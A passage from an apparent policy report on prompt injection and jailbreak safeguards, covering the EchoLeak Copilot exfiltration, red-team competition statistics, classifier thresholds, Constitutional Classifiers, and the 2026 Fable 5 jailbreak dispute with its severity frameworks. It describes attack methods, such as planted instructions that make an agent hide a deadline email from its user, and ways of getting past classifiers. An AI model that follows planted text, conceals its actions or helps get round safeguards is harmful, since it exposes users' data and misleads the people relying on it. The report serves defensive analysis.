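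The comparison with fraud is reasonable up to a point. Both use words to get a person or an AI system to misuse their access, and both change as defences improve. People still use banks and email even though fraud persists. If OpenAI can make successful attacks rare and expensive enough, many users may sensibly accept the remaining risk in return for an agent that handles their errands.

However, the victim of an ordinary scam usually sees the message and has some chance to become suspicious. In the tax example, the user may never read the stranger's email, because they asked for a summary to avoid doing so. The deception works on a product that the deployer supplies. If a bank clerk believed a forged letter and posted a customer's file to a stranger, few customers would blame only the forger.

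Fraudsters also face people who differ from one another, whereas a deployer may run the same model for millions of users, so a text that works against one user's agent may work against many others. The deployer also decides how much its agent can do. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, a report for Fortune, notes that experts call the risks "a feature not a bug". That seems right, at least in the sense that people want these agents because they act on what they read. But a company that sells this ability can less easily describe abuse of it as a misfortune from outside.

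OpenAI says it wants people to be able to trust an agent as they would a highly competent, security-aware colleague. In the same post, it advises users to limit the agent's access to sites where they are logged in and to avoid broad requests, such as asking it to review their emails and take whatever action is needed. These precautions suggest that the agent does not yet merit that level of trust.

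### EchoLeak

The flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Willison wrote about shows how the sequence can occur in a widely used product. Copilot is an office assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's data. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and could draw on a user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could extract data from it by emailing an employee. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak.

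An attacker could have obtained anything in the model's context, according to the team's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). That included the user's conversation with Copilot, any documents Copilot had fetched, and details such as names that it had loaded in advance. The attacker could not get the whole mailbox at once, but could ask for the most sensitive item available.

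The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the user didn't have to click a link or open the email. The user did have to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the attacker's message, but that is normal use of the product. Ravia writes that, as far as the team knew, administrators couldn't have prevented the attack by changing settings, nor users by changing their behaviour. Microsoft had several defences, including a classifier built to catch injected instructions, and the researchers got past all of them.

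Microsoft's public record of the flaw, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in an international catalogue of known security flaws, is much shorter. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) quotes the company's advisory, which describes a "command injection" that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, gives a publication date of 11 June 2025 and a severity of 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. The copy in GCVE, another vulnerability database, has a tag for services that only the vendor hosts.

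Consistent with that tag, Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and customers had nothing to install, Information Security Buzz reports. Aim published its findings only afterwards, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Customers were therefore exposed for roughly four months to a flaw that Microsoft knew about but they didn't. Keeping quiet was probably sensible, since publication would have helped attackers, but it meant that customers couldn't decide for themselves whether to switch Copilot off.

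There is no sign that anyone used EchoLeak to steal data. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and The Hacker News found no evidence of malicious use. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, also reports no attacks in its timeline. Most of this reassurance depends on Microsoft, which ran the service and was best placed to know. Aim sells protection against this kind of attack, so it had a reason to stress the flaw's severity. But the severity score also appears in the official record, and Microsoft treated the flaw as real.

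EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers and harmed nobody, so it doesn't show how often such attacks happen. It is better evidence that they were foreseeable. Willison called it an extended variant of attacks that people had already seen in a dozen products. Microsoft had built a classifier against injected instructions, so it clearly expected somebody to try.

### What competitions found

Public competitions let people attack AI systems safely and offer prize money that encourages them to try hard. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on one that the security company Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it, and the prizes totaled $171,800. Almost 2,000 participants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 invented scenarios with simulated tools. In one scenario, the agent was a shopping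 assistant that knew its user was 14 years old, and participants had to get it to buy a gun. In another, they tried to obtain a different patient's medical records.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of behaviour tested. Attacks through planted content had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, such as misusing a tool, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

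These percentages are higher than 3.4% because Zou and colleagues divided successes by user sessions, which could each include many attempts. Participants also chose which attacks to try, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Still, with a gap this large, a deployer probably can't estimate its exposure to planted instructions by testing only what users type.

The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the strongest attacks against 19 models, including some that hadn't taken part. A single query broke the rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries raised that to nearly 100% for most models. Attacks that beat the more resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too. An attacker can therefore develop attacks on one system and use them on another, which makes it less useful for a deployer to watch for failed attempts on its own system.

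*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer competition that dealt only with indirect injection. In it, 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios for prizes totalling $40,000. The agents used office and shopping tools, worked on software, or operated graphical screens with a mouse and keyboard. Participants planted their text in places an outsider could plausibly control, such as product reviews, comments on code, and web advertisements.

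An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent performed the harmful action and its final answer to the user gave no hint that anything had gone wrong. In one scenario, the user asked for urgent emails, and the attacker had planted instructions for the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeded, the user saw a normal-looking list and missed the deadline. Agents often keep a log of their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues doubt that users can effectively inspect logs that long and complex.

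After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, about 3.2%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Successes on each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas by the end.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single planted text. Participants could see the whole conversation beforehand and knew which tool call they had to trigger, advantages that a real attacker would often lack. But other rules made attacks harder. An attack generally counted as a failure if the agent disclosed the action to the user, even though disclosure doesn't undo an action such as sending an email. Participants also varied greatly in skill, and a few experts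 contributed a disproportionate share of the successes. The average success rate therefore reflects the mix of participants more than what a skilled and informed attacker could achieve.

### Current injection rates

The models in both competitions are now old, and the lowest published attack success rates have fallen since. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, on a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injections. Attackers succeeded on 0.2% of single attempts and within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. The 15-attempt rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports figures from OpenAI's own tests, which use different attacks. For older Claude models, the table also draws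 on The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and on VentureBeat.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Gray Swan, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | VentureBeat |
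| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, indirect injection | – | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | OpenAI's indirect tests | 3.77% | – | TechRepublic |

Only the three rows for Gray Swan's indirect-injection benchmark are directly comparable, because success rates depend on the test. For example, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in the public competition, where the total included participants' failed experiments, compared with 4.7% in a benchmark of very strong attacks.

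If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The benchmark found 63%, probably because some scenarios, like some forbidden requests, are much harder to attack than others. A deployer can't take much comfort from the lower figure without knowing whether its product resembles the easier or the harder scenarios.

The deployer's choice of where the agent works can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment, but on a graphical interface the attacker got through within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time, even with added safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5, a later model, in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic ran that test itself, and 129 scenarios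 are few compared with the range of pages on the web, but the result is good evidence that browser agents don't have to be easy to hijack.

Cheaper models may bring more risk. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's low-cost model released in October 2026, was less resistant to hidden commands on a Gray Swan benchmark than the larger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). Most of its remaining weakness was in operating graphical screens. In other tests, where attackers adapted to its responses, it largely matched Anthropic's best models. A deployer that picks a small model to save money on a browser agent should therefore check its test results for browser use.

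OpenAI's figures again show that models resist attacks from users much better than attacks that arrive through documents. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by the company's attack program and 3.77% of indirect ones. TechRepublic points out that these are shares of attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it covers. It also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions, and that it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. So resistance to planted instructions and refusal of malicious requests don't always improve together. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced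 newer models on 9 November, so the September results don't describe the company's latest systems.

All these rates depend on how hard the attacker tries. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) tested a defensive training method on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. On one set of fixed injections, 4.4% of attacks succeeded. On a different benchmark, against a second model trained to attack the defended one, 57.4% succeeded. Another training method did worse on the fixed set, at 29.6%, but better against the trained attacker, at 37.0%. A deployer that chose between the two using only the fixed test would have picked the defence that the trained attacker beat more often.

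Even a 0.2% success rate can matter when sending another email costs almost nothing. If an attacker reached 100,000 assistants at that rate, about 200 would follow his instructions. A mass mailing would probably succeed less often, because the attacker wouldn't know what each assistant could do and the deployer might notice the pattern. But he could test the attack on his own copy of a publicly sold product, and he needs only a few successes if the victims have something worth stealing.

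### What the deployer could have done

The case for holding deployers to a duty is stronger for indirect injection than for most jailbreaks. The user in the tax example didn't try to get anything forbidden, and the EchoLeak researchers knew of nothing Copilot's users could have done differently. Users can sometimes lower the risk by giving narrower instructions or reading a confirmation box, but they can't be expected to judge text they have asked a machine to read for them.

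Many deployers forbid misuse in their terms of service and suspend customers who break them. An attacker who only sends emails or edits a web page hasn't agreed to those terms and has no account to suspend. A court might still hold him liable if anybody found him, but the deployer can't use a contract to make him bear the loss.

The deployer's choices also determined how much a planted sentence could do. Microsoft let messages from outside an organisation enter the same context as the organisation's private documents. Ravia considers this mixing the core of the problem, because a stranger's email should not be able to draw on data the stranger couldn't see. Microsoft was also the only party that could repair the service, and its customers didn't have to do anything when it did.

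If the NCSC and OpenAI are right that nobody can prevent every injection, a duty to do so would make little sense. It would in effect make deployers fully responsible for these attacks, and some would withdraw products that most users are glad to have. But the NCSC and OpenAI statements also make it very hard for a deployer to call an attack unforeseeable. A fair duty would therefore depend less on whether the model was fooled on a particular day and more on which tools and data the deployer connected to it, and how quickly the deployer acted after learning of a weakness. A business that connects an ordinary email assistant it bought to its own payment system has also made a choice about what to connect, even if it never trained a model or wrote any of the assistant's code.

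## Filtering requests and answers, and the 2026 dispute over Fable 5

Safety classifiers like the one the EchoLeak researchers got past also screen users' requests and models' answers. In June 2026, a dispute over how well such filters must work took one of the world's most capable models offline for nearly three weeks.

Companies usually combine filters with other safeguards. Before release, the model maker trains the model to refuse forbidden requests. When the model is in use, an input classifier reads each request before the model answers, and an output classifier reads the answer before or while the user sees it. Afterwards, people and programs search stored conversations for misuse that got through. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that some developers also run classifiers on the model's activations,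 the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

Several layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose the model wrongly answers 10% of forbidden requests, and the input and output classifiers each miss 10%. If the misses are independent, all three layers fail together only 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% of the time. In practice they are unlikely to be independent, because a disguise that gets a request past a classifier will often get it past the model too. False alarms also add up, so if each layer wrongly stops 1% of honest requests, the three together can stop nearly 3%.

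### Choosing a threshold

A classifier gives each text a score, and the company blocks every text that scores at or above some cut-off c. Two rates describe how well this works:

detection rate = P(score ≥ c | malicious)

false-alarm rate = P(score ≥ c | honest)

Lowering the cut-off raises both. Since attackers are rare, even a small false-alarm rate affects many more honest users than attackers. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 10 are malicious, and its filter catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of honest ones. On average it stops 9.9 attacks and about 10,000 honest requests. The share of blocked requests that really are malicious is

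9.9 / (9.9 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.1%

This filter blocks about a thousand honest people for every attacker it stops. It may still be worth annoying that many users to prevent one serious attempt at a biological weapon, but not to prevent a rude poem.

The trade-off for stopping the last few attacks is worse than the average suggests. The rates in this table are invented, but with classifiers the trade-off typically worsens as more attacks are stopped.

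| Cut-off | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Attacks stopped, of 10 | Honest requests blocked | Honest requests blocked per additional attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 111 |
| Medium | 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Low | 99.9% | 5% | 9.99 | 50,000 | about 444,000 |

A company that promised to let no attack through would have to lower its filter's cut-off until the filter blocked nearly everything. Ball and colleagues' theorem about fast filters is another reason to distrust such a promise.

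Some honest users get more false alarms than others. The people a filter against cyberattacks wrongly blocks are mostly programmers and security staff, because their questions resemble an attacker's. An average false alarm rate of 1% could mean that most customers never notice the filter while a few find the product almost unusable.

Published safety scores often cover only one of the two rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that a single jailbreak attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, its figures for chemical weapons were 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, and includes a test of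 whether the refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. A deployer choosing a model needs to know both rates, preferably measured on requests like those its own customers make.

Monitoring can use evidence that a filter for single requests doesn't use, though it can't take back a harmful answer. With the filter in the example, an honest user who sends 20 requests sets off 0.2 alarms on average, while an attacker who sends 20 malicious ones sets off nearly 20. If alarms were independent, only about one honest account in a thousand would set off three or more, and a company could act against accounts with much more confidence than against single messages. The real share of honest accounts is higher, because a security engineer whose work sets off one alarm will probably set off another the next day. An attacker can also spread requests over many accounts.

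### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published two attempts to improve this trade-off. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of the kinds of content a model may and may not provide. It might allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model uses the list to write many example requests and answers on both sides of the line. Programs then translate these into other languages and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and the team uses the resulting examples to train an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier scores an answer while the model is still writing it, so it can stop the answer partway through. If a new danger appears, the team can change the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

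In Anthropic's own test, 86% of synthetic jailbreak attempts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* calls this an 81.6% reduction, but the success rate fell by 81.6 percentage points, or about 95%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 extra refusals per million requests. The classifiers also raised the cost of computation by 23.7%. An earlier prototype had withstood thousands of hours of attacks by volunteers but, in words TechRadar quotes, had "impractically high refusal rates". Successful attackers mostly got around the classifiers by putting dangerous requests in harmless terms or adding irrelevant detail.

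Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The earlier output classifier evaluated each answer without the question, so it could miss an answer that was dangerous only in context. The new classifier evaluates the whole exchange, which takes more computation. The team therefore added a first check that needs less computation because it uses activations the model already produces, and only suspicious exchanges go on to the new classifier.

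This design also reduces false alarms. If the first check flagged 5% of honest exchanges and the second wrongly confirmed 1% of those, the filter would block only 0.05% of honest exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. CNAS cites over 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts that produced no universal jailbreaks, although testers did find narrower ones.

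Attackers improved at about the same time. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger method for attacking models whose internals the attacker can't see, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS. To defend against such methods, developers often have to go back to blocking more requests that are harmless, as Anthropic did when it released Fable 5.

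### A model released with a wide margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which the company considered better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 went to the general public, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of approved partners for defensive security work. Fable 5's safeguards were therefore the main thing keeping ordinary customers, and any attackers among them, from using the model's full abilities.

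Much of what is public about those safeguards comes from Anthropic, which built them and was later the target of the government's order. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it set the classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this band of requests a "safety margin", and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous model. In the table above, this is a low cut-off. Anthropic expected honest users to find the blocking frustrating, but accepted this so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

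A more detailed list that Anthropic published in July, after the dispute, divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- "Prohibited" requests, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- "High-risk dual use", such as breaking into a system to test it, which they should also block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users.
- "Low-risk dual use", such as finding flaws that other models can already find, of which they block a large fraction as part of the margin.
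- "Benign" requests, such as debugging, which they should allow but sometimes block by mistake.

Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, so that it could investigate jailbreaks and stop attacks that got through. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company says this policy caused real problems with customers. A business that sends confidential code to a model has good reason to want the code deleted at once, but an AI company that deletes everything immediately can't look back for an attacker's earlier attempts. Monitoring therefore takes some privacy from customers to protect other people.

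According to the same statement, Anthropic, government bodies and outside testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before release, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. CNAS adds that, according to Anthropic's own documentation, the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Both accounts can be true if the institute's method unlocked only some kinds of request, but the second makes the safeguards sound much easier to get past.

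### The order of 12 June

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which Amazon researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening and the next morning. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, names Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as the first to raise concerns, and says it is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

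The two sides describe the following day differently. Officials told Axios they spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

The order used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Peter Swire, a professor at Georgia Tech, said in Scientific American's *The U.S.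 restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* that the real goal was to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the model.

Companies that had built products on Fable 5 also lost the model that evening, although they had no control over its safeguards. Greenberg Traurig advised them to look for any software that might automatically send requests to the suspended models, and to check their legal obligations and promises to customers before switching to another model. A deployer that relies on one supplier's filter therefore also bears the risk that a regulator will reject that filter.

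### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it reluctantly imposed the order after he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking also attributed the order to Anthropic's response, telling Axios that none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the bypass or pause access.

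One official told Axios that the administration didn't see other models as national-security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* quotes a claim that the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence agency, had Mythos breaking into classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". If the claim is accurate, officials had good reason to worry about what the model could do without safeguards. But the claim doesn't establish that Amazon's technique gave anyone access to that ability.

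The evidence is weaker for another concern, that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Nolan cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected this. Semafor couldn't say how officials had reached that suspicion, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in their conversations.

There is a reasonable case for the order even if some of these claims are false. Officials had a warning from a technically competent company and couldn't immediately know how much attackers could extract with the technique. They could reverse a suspension later, but not the release of an exploit to an attacker. This argument better supports a short pause for testing than 18 days of export controls.

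Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers".

That claim would be close to true if any bypass were enough to justify a withdrawal. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant, and the UK AI Security Institute's experience with the systems it has tested supports this. But Sacks described a demand to fix one reported problem, and officials applied it to a model they considered unusually dangerous. Companies could tolerate such a rule if they could fix each new jailbreak quickly. Techzine reports that OpenAI, apparently worried by the case, held back the public release of its GPT-5.6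 models and chose a staged release. The order therefore seems to have slowed deployment elsewhere in the industry, but it didn't halt it.

Anthropic had a better argument about procedure. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. A company that receives an order without specific details can't easily tell whether it has to block one prompt, every variation of that prompt or every request that could help an attacker.

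### What Amazon's researchers found

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read the report and rejected the government's interpretation. She helped create Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first programmes for rewarding people who report software flaws, and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Anthropic gave her the report and so chose its own reviewer, but she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her, according to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes.

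Moussouris explains in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, because defenders have to find a flaw, fix it and check that the fix holds. She argues that nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at defence.

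Some of the results were closer to an attack than this description suggests. Anthropic acknowledges that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's concerns centred on such "proofs of concept", according to people familiar with them cited in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Security teams use these to understand a flaw and confirm that they have fixed it, but an attacker can use the same code as a starting point for attacking systems whose owners haven't yet installed the fix.

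To find out whether Fable 5 had added anything, Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and older model. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, told Axios that the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models.

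This is good evidence that Amazon's particular results gave an attacker little he couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what the technique could have produced on harder material. Flaws that are already public, or that researchers planted for a test, may be much easier to find than those only the best model could find. To settle the question, someone would have to use the technique on flaws that other models miss and compare the results with those from an unguarded Mythos 5. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it describes its comparison only for the flaws in the report.

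The suspension also hurt defenders. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had used an earlier Mythos model to find 271 flaws that it later fixed in a single version, according to Scientific American. Stamos organised an open letter against the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. Many defenders had other tools, but so did attackers, and the order took the strongest one away from everyone who had been using it legitimately.

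### The repair

The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group on 26 June. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that this group consisted of over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned on 1 July.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends it to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more.

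The 99% figure applies to one known technique and doesn't measure protection against new ones. The repair's effect is also limited, because Anthropic had just reported that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene, somebody who repeats Amazon's experiment may still get much the same result. The new classifier can, however, prevent people from using the same wording to reach flaws that only the stronger model could find.

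In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that coding and debugging make up the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Anthropic blocked the technique, but with the kind of drawback for defenders that she had predicted. How much this matters depends on how often requests fall back to Opus 4.8 and how much worse it is at the task. An engineer loses little unless the problem needs the stronger model, in which case the loss may be great.

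According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that summary is fair, it supports Anthropic's view that the original safeguards had no serious defect. But the summary is Anthropic's own, and the company published it on the day the government lifted its order.

Independent tests published later, on 29 July, are more useful evidence. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. It found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000, but found one for Grok 4.5 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. This puts Fable 5 among the best-protected models of that summer. The tests can't show how the safeguards of 9 June would have performed, since FAR.AI published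 the results after the repair.

Anthropic also opened a channel for outsiders to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises it for letting anyone submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, and for leaving researchers free to warn other companies whose models have the same weakness. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel covers only cybersecurity, so someone who finds a way to get help with chemical weapons can't use it to warn Anthropic.

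### Four criteria for severity

Much of the dispute arose because there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published a draft with four criteria at the start of July (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

Capability gain is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with the tools he already has. Breadth is the number of targets and tasks the technique works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

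The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with a capability gain of zero gets level 0 whatever its other features. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level, for instance if a fix is unlikely soon, but they can't lower it.

The table applies the criteria to Amazon's bypass and to an imaginary universal jailbreak. In the imaginary case, a specialist team spends months finding a single prompt that gives a novice most of Mythos 5's abilities, then reports it privately to Anthropic. The ratings are estimates based on the draft's descriptions.

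| Criterion | Amazon's bypass | Imaginary universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right | Very high |
| Breadth | Moderate: several flaws, but one kind of task | Very high |
| Ease of weaponization | Moderate: a simple request followed by manual steps | Very high |
| Discoverability | High once the press had described it | Zero while it stays private |

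On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass gets level 0, however easy it was to use and however many people had read about it. An official who believed it gave access to Mythos's special abilities would score it much higher on the same scale. The criteria alone therefore wouldn't have ended the disagreement of 12 June, but they would have directed both sides to the testable question of whether the jailbroken model could do anything that other models couldn't.

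The hypothetical jailbreak is dangerous even while nobody else knows about it, because another team might find it. If somebody posts it online, its discoverability score rises from the lowest to the highest, although the model hasn't changed. A company that receives a report of such a jailbreak therefore has reason to act quickly, even if the person reporting it promises to keep quiet.

Severity also changes as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been severe, but one that lets a model find it today gains the attacker nothing because every security scanner already detects it.

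This moving baseline makes sense for estimating extra harm, but it is awkward as a test of responsibility because the more a cheap, poorly guarded model can do, the lower the capability gain from jailbreaking any other model. FAR.AI could break Grok 4.5 in its weakest area for $24. If several companies all sold models with the same dangerous ability and the same weak safeguards, each could cite the others' models and score its own jailbreak at zero. That is acceptable for deciding which jailbreaks to repair first, but probably not for a court deciding who contributed to an attack.

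CNAS proposed different criteria during the suspension. They cover how many kinds of request a jailbreak unlocks, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the method. They also cover whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange, through a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task as an agent. Anthropic's draft has no separate criterion for this last point, although a method that works throughout a long task can do much more damage than one that produces a single forbidden paragraph. CNAS also recommends that US government bodies receive reports, reproduce the attacks and test them on models across the industry. This would address a conflict of interest, since a company that scores jailbreaks of its own product has a financial reason to find that they add nothing.

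According to Kumari in *Explained*, the project had moved by late 2026 to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware found the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but couldn't confirm how much Anthropic had contributed. The article also compares the framework to CVSS, the standard severity scale for ordinary software flaws.

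The Forum grades the four criteria, under slightly different names, from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope make up a severity rating, ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up a likelihood rating, and the two combine into a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain still matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the result. It gets a 3 when the jailbroken model can carry out cyberattacks about as well as a model without safeguards. A 0 means the company should still handle the jailbreak through its ordinary policies and security procedures.

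The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

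## Limiting what a deceived system can do

Training and filters lower the chance that an attack gets through. A deployer can also assume that one eventually will, and limit what the system can do afterwards. In the earlier formula for the theft of the tax documents, this means assuming the chance that the model follows the planted instruction is 1, and reducing another factor to zero, such as the chance that the data can leave.

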